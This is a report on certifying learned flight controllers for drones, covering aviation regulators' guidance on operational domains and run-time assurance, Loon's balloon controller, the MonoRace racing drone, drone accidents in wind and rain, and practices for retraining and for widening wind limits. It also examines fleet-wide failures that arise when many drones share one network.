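EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned part. For a drone, the operational domain might include winds up to 12 m/s and payloads up to 1.3 kg. The ODD would include the tilt angles, speeds and motor commands that the policy receives in those conditions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) defines an ODD through such data,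 whereas developers of self-driving cars usually start from driving scenarios.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants, among other things, where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect degraded performance and data drift in service. The German Aerospace Center found no further guidance on how to define these domains, so it proposes its own method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

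EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to the latest draft of its guidance, along with operations in which no person is present. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are also writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so developers of reinforcement-learning policies may have to wait longer for agreed methods.

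ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is a standard for run-time assurance. It describes an architecture much like Simplex, with a recovery function as the fallback. One of its worked examples is a neural network for adaptive flight control. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of rigour that a safety assessment requires, but the learned part need not have passed the usual software process. The drone's operating limits should therefore exclude any wind that its recovery function cannot handle.

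The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats adaptation as a separate question. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which can continue to learn in operation. Tasim and Sun's networks belong to the first group and Pan and colleagues' retrained policy to the second. Neural-Fly is harder to place because its network is fixed but 12 coefficients change in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) is the final report of a three-year US project that assessed run-time assurance among other methods. It still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

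The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. The law firm Pillsbury explains that manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards and set the speed and weather limits themselves. Operators would have to stay within those limits. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that the FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 3 December.

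| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Relevance to a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Learning assurance and the two domains |
| FAA roadmap | Published in July 2024 | Learned and learning AI |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act |
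| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Development and assurance of machine learning |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active, last updated in November 2021 | Run-time assurance |
| FAA Part 108 | Proposed in August 2025; final rule under review | Weather and speed limits set by manufacturers |

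### Balloons over the Pacific

Learned controllers have also operated outside the laboratory. *Autonomous Navigation of Stratospheric Balloons Using Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes one that steered balloons for Loon, an Alphabet company that provided internet access from the stratosphere. The balloons had no engines to push them sideways, so to stay near a point on the ground they rose or sank into layers where the wind blew in a useful direction. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller did better than Loon's previous algorithm.

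A balloon measures the wind only at its own height, and forecasts for other heights can be wrong. The researchers combined the forecast with the balloon's measurements using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the wind at each height and how uncertain that estimate is. The network received both the estimate and its uncertainty, so it could respond differently to a wind the balloon had just measured and one known only from a forecast. In training, the researchers added random variations to historical winds.

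The experiment shows that a learned policy can work for weeks in real weather. However, a poor decision did little harm, because if a balloon drifted out of range, the controller could search for a wind to bring it back. A drone close to a building may have less than a second to correct an error.

### Racing drones at 28 m/s

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster flights. The 966 g drone won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions in a knockout tournament. A small network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, using position estimates from one camera and the drone's motion sensors. The drone reached 28.23 m/s and completed two laps of the 11-gate course in 16.56 seconds. *Science Robotics* published the study on 14 October 2026, according to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the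 best human pilots*.

The indoor race does not support an outdoor wind limit of 28 m/s, although at top speed the drone met as much relative wind as it would hovering in a 28 m/s gale. The policy could handle large aerodynamic forces, but those forces came from the drone's own motion, and the hall had no natural gusts.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of its failures to development or hardware problems. In simulation, all the networks succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted real lap times well, but it predicted crash rates less well because it left out errors in the camera-based position estimate.

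Several real crashes began with sensor problems. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g maximum, and bent camera cables corrupted up to 75% of the images on some flights. In a race among four autonomous drones, the winning system flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other aircraft. The operating limits for such a drone would therefore have to cover its acceleration and the presence of other aircraft, as well as the weather.

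### Accidents in wind and rain

In June 2016, Facebook's solar-powered Aquila drone, which had a conventional autopilot, broke part of its right wing just before landing in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the wind had strengthened and lifted the aircraft above its approach path. The autopilot lowered the nose to return to the path, which raised the airspeed beyond what the wing could withstand. The accident shows why an airspeed limit has to leave room for the controller's own response to a gust.

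In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Oregon. NTSB records trace the crashes to faulty readings from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The readings made the software register a landing while the drones were still in the air, so it cut the motors. An earlier software update had made the lidar more prone to such errors in rain. The public accounts attribute the crashes to the sensor and the landing logic and don't mention a learned controller, but retraining a network could introduce the same kind of fault.

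### Updating the controller

After a failure or an unexplained alarm, engineers should find the cause in the flight logs before they retrain anything. The logs should therefore record the raw sensor readings, the policy's commands, the battery voltage, the software version and the time of every switch to the fallback. Without the commands and voltage, an engineer cannot tell whether a drone drifted because the policy commanded too little lean or because the motors could not produce enough thrust.

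Bahnam and colleagues followed most of this cycle when their accelerometer saturated. In flight recordings, its readings differed sharply from the drone model's predictions during a steep dive. Retraining the policy on more varied aerodynamics would not have fixed this fault. The team changed the position estimator to use the model's predictions whenever the two disagreed too much. They then ran the new estimator on recordings of the failed flights, and it correctly reconstructed the path into the gate. The policy that won the time trial had completed two of four flights with the old estimator and completed all three flights with the new one, although three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

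When the policy causes a failure, engineers can add the recorded wind or payload to the simulator and retrain. They must then run both the old tests and the new one, and each past failure should become a permanent test. If the fallback and monitor stay the same, the ASTM standard is intended to keep changes to the aircraft's approval small when engineers upgrade the learned part. The new policy still needs its own evidence and a newly calibrated detector.

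The operator can then widen the limits in stages, starting with one drone over empty ground. Equal steps in drag are safer than equal steps in wind speed. Raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s increases drag by 56%, while two 25% increases in drag raise the limit first to 8.9 m/s and then to 10 m/s. Because a policy can fail abruptly, engineers should fly somewhat beyond the proposed limit at each stage. They should count only flights that met the stronger wind. A shrinking thrust margin or an unexpected rise in tracking error is a reason to stop, even if nothing has crashed.

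### What cautious flights leave out

Thousands of successful flights below a wind limit are weak evidence for raising it. The one-line system from earlier, for example, gave perfectly regular results until the disturbance passed 0.5, and then diverged.

If a fallback takes over at every alarm, engineers also cannot tell from the logs whether the learned controller would have recovered. They might later take the lack of crashes as evidence either that the alarms were necessary or that they were unnecessary. They can simulate the learned controller from the moment of each alarm, using the recorded wind, but the result depends on the simulator being accurate in the conditions where they have the least data.

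Planned flights can provide some of the evidence needed to raise a drone's wind limit. Flying upwind at 12 m/s in an 8 m/s wind produces the same drag as hovering in a 20 m/s wind, while staying within a wind limit of 8 m/s. If its margin shrinks, the drone can reduce the relative wind at once by stopping. Such a flight tests the motors, the drag model and the policy's response to a large lean. It cannot reproduce the gusts of a 20 m/s wind, so the final increases in the limit still need flights in stronger natural wind.

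### When a whole fleet shares one network

If every drone in a fleet runs the same network, a gap in its training affects all of them. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of crashing on any day. If the crashes are independent, the fleet loses one drone a day on average, and the chance of losing ten or more on the same day is below one in ten million. If the crashes instead all come from a type of wind that occurs on 1% of days and always makes the network fail, the average is the same, but the operator loses all 100 drones at once. The chance of this happening within a year is 97%.

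Shared weather also makes the fleet's safety record weaker evidence. If the outcomes of 100 flights on one afternoon have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much evidence as five independent flights. Installing different networks on different drones helps only if the networks make different errors. Networks trained in the same simulator can make the same errors, because none of them has trained in winds that the simulator omits.

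To limit the damage from a faulty update, an operator can first install each update on a few drones at sites with different weather, and leave the rest on the old version until the new one has flown in strong wind. A fallback that does not use the network or its wind estimate removes one common cause of failure. The first drone that a gust front reaches can also warn the others. At 15 m/s, the front takes more than five minutes to cross 5 km, which could give them time to land.
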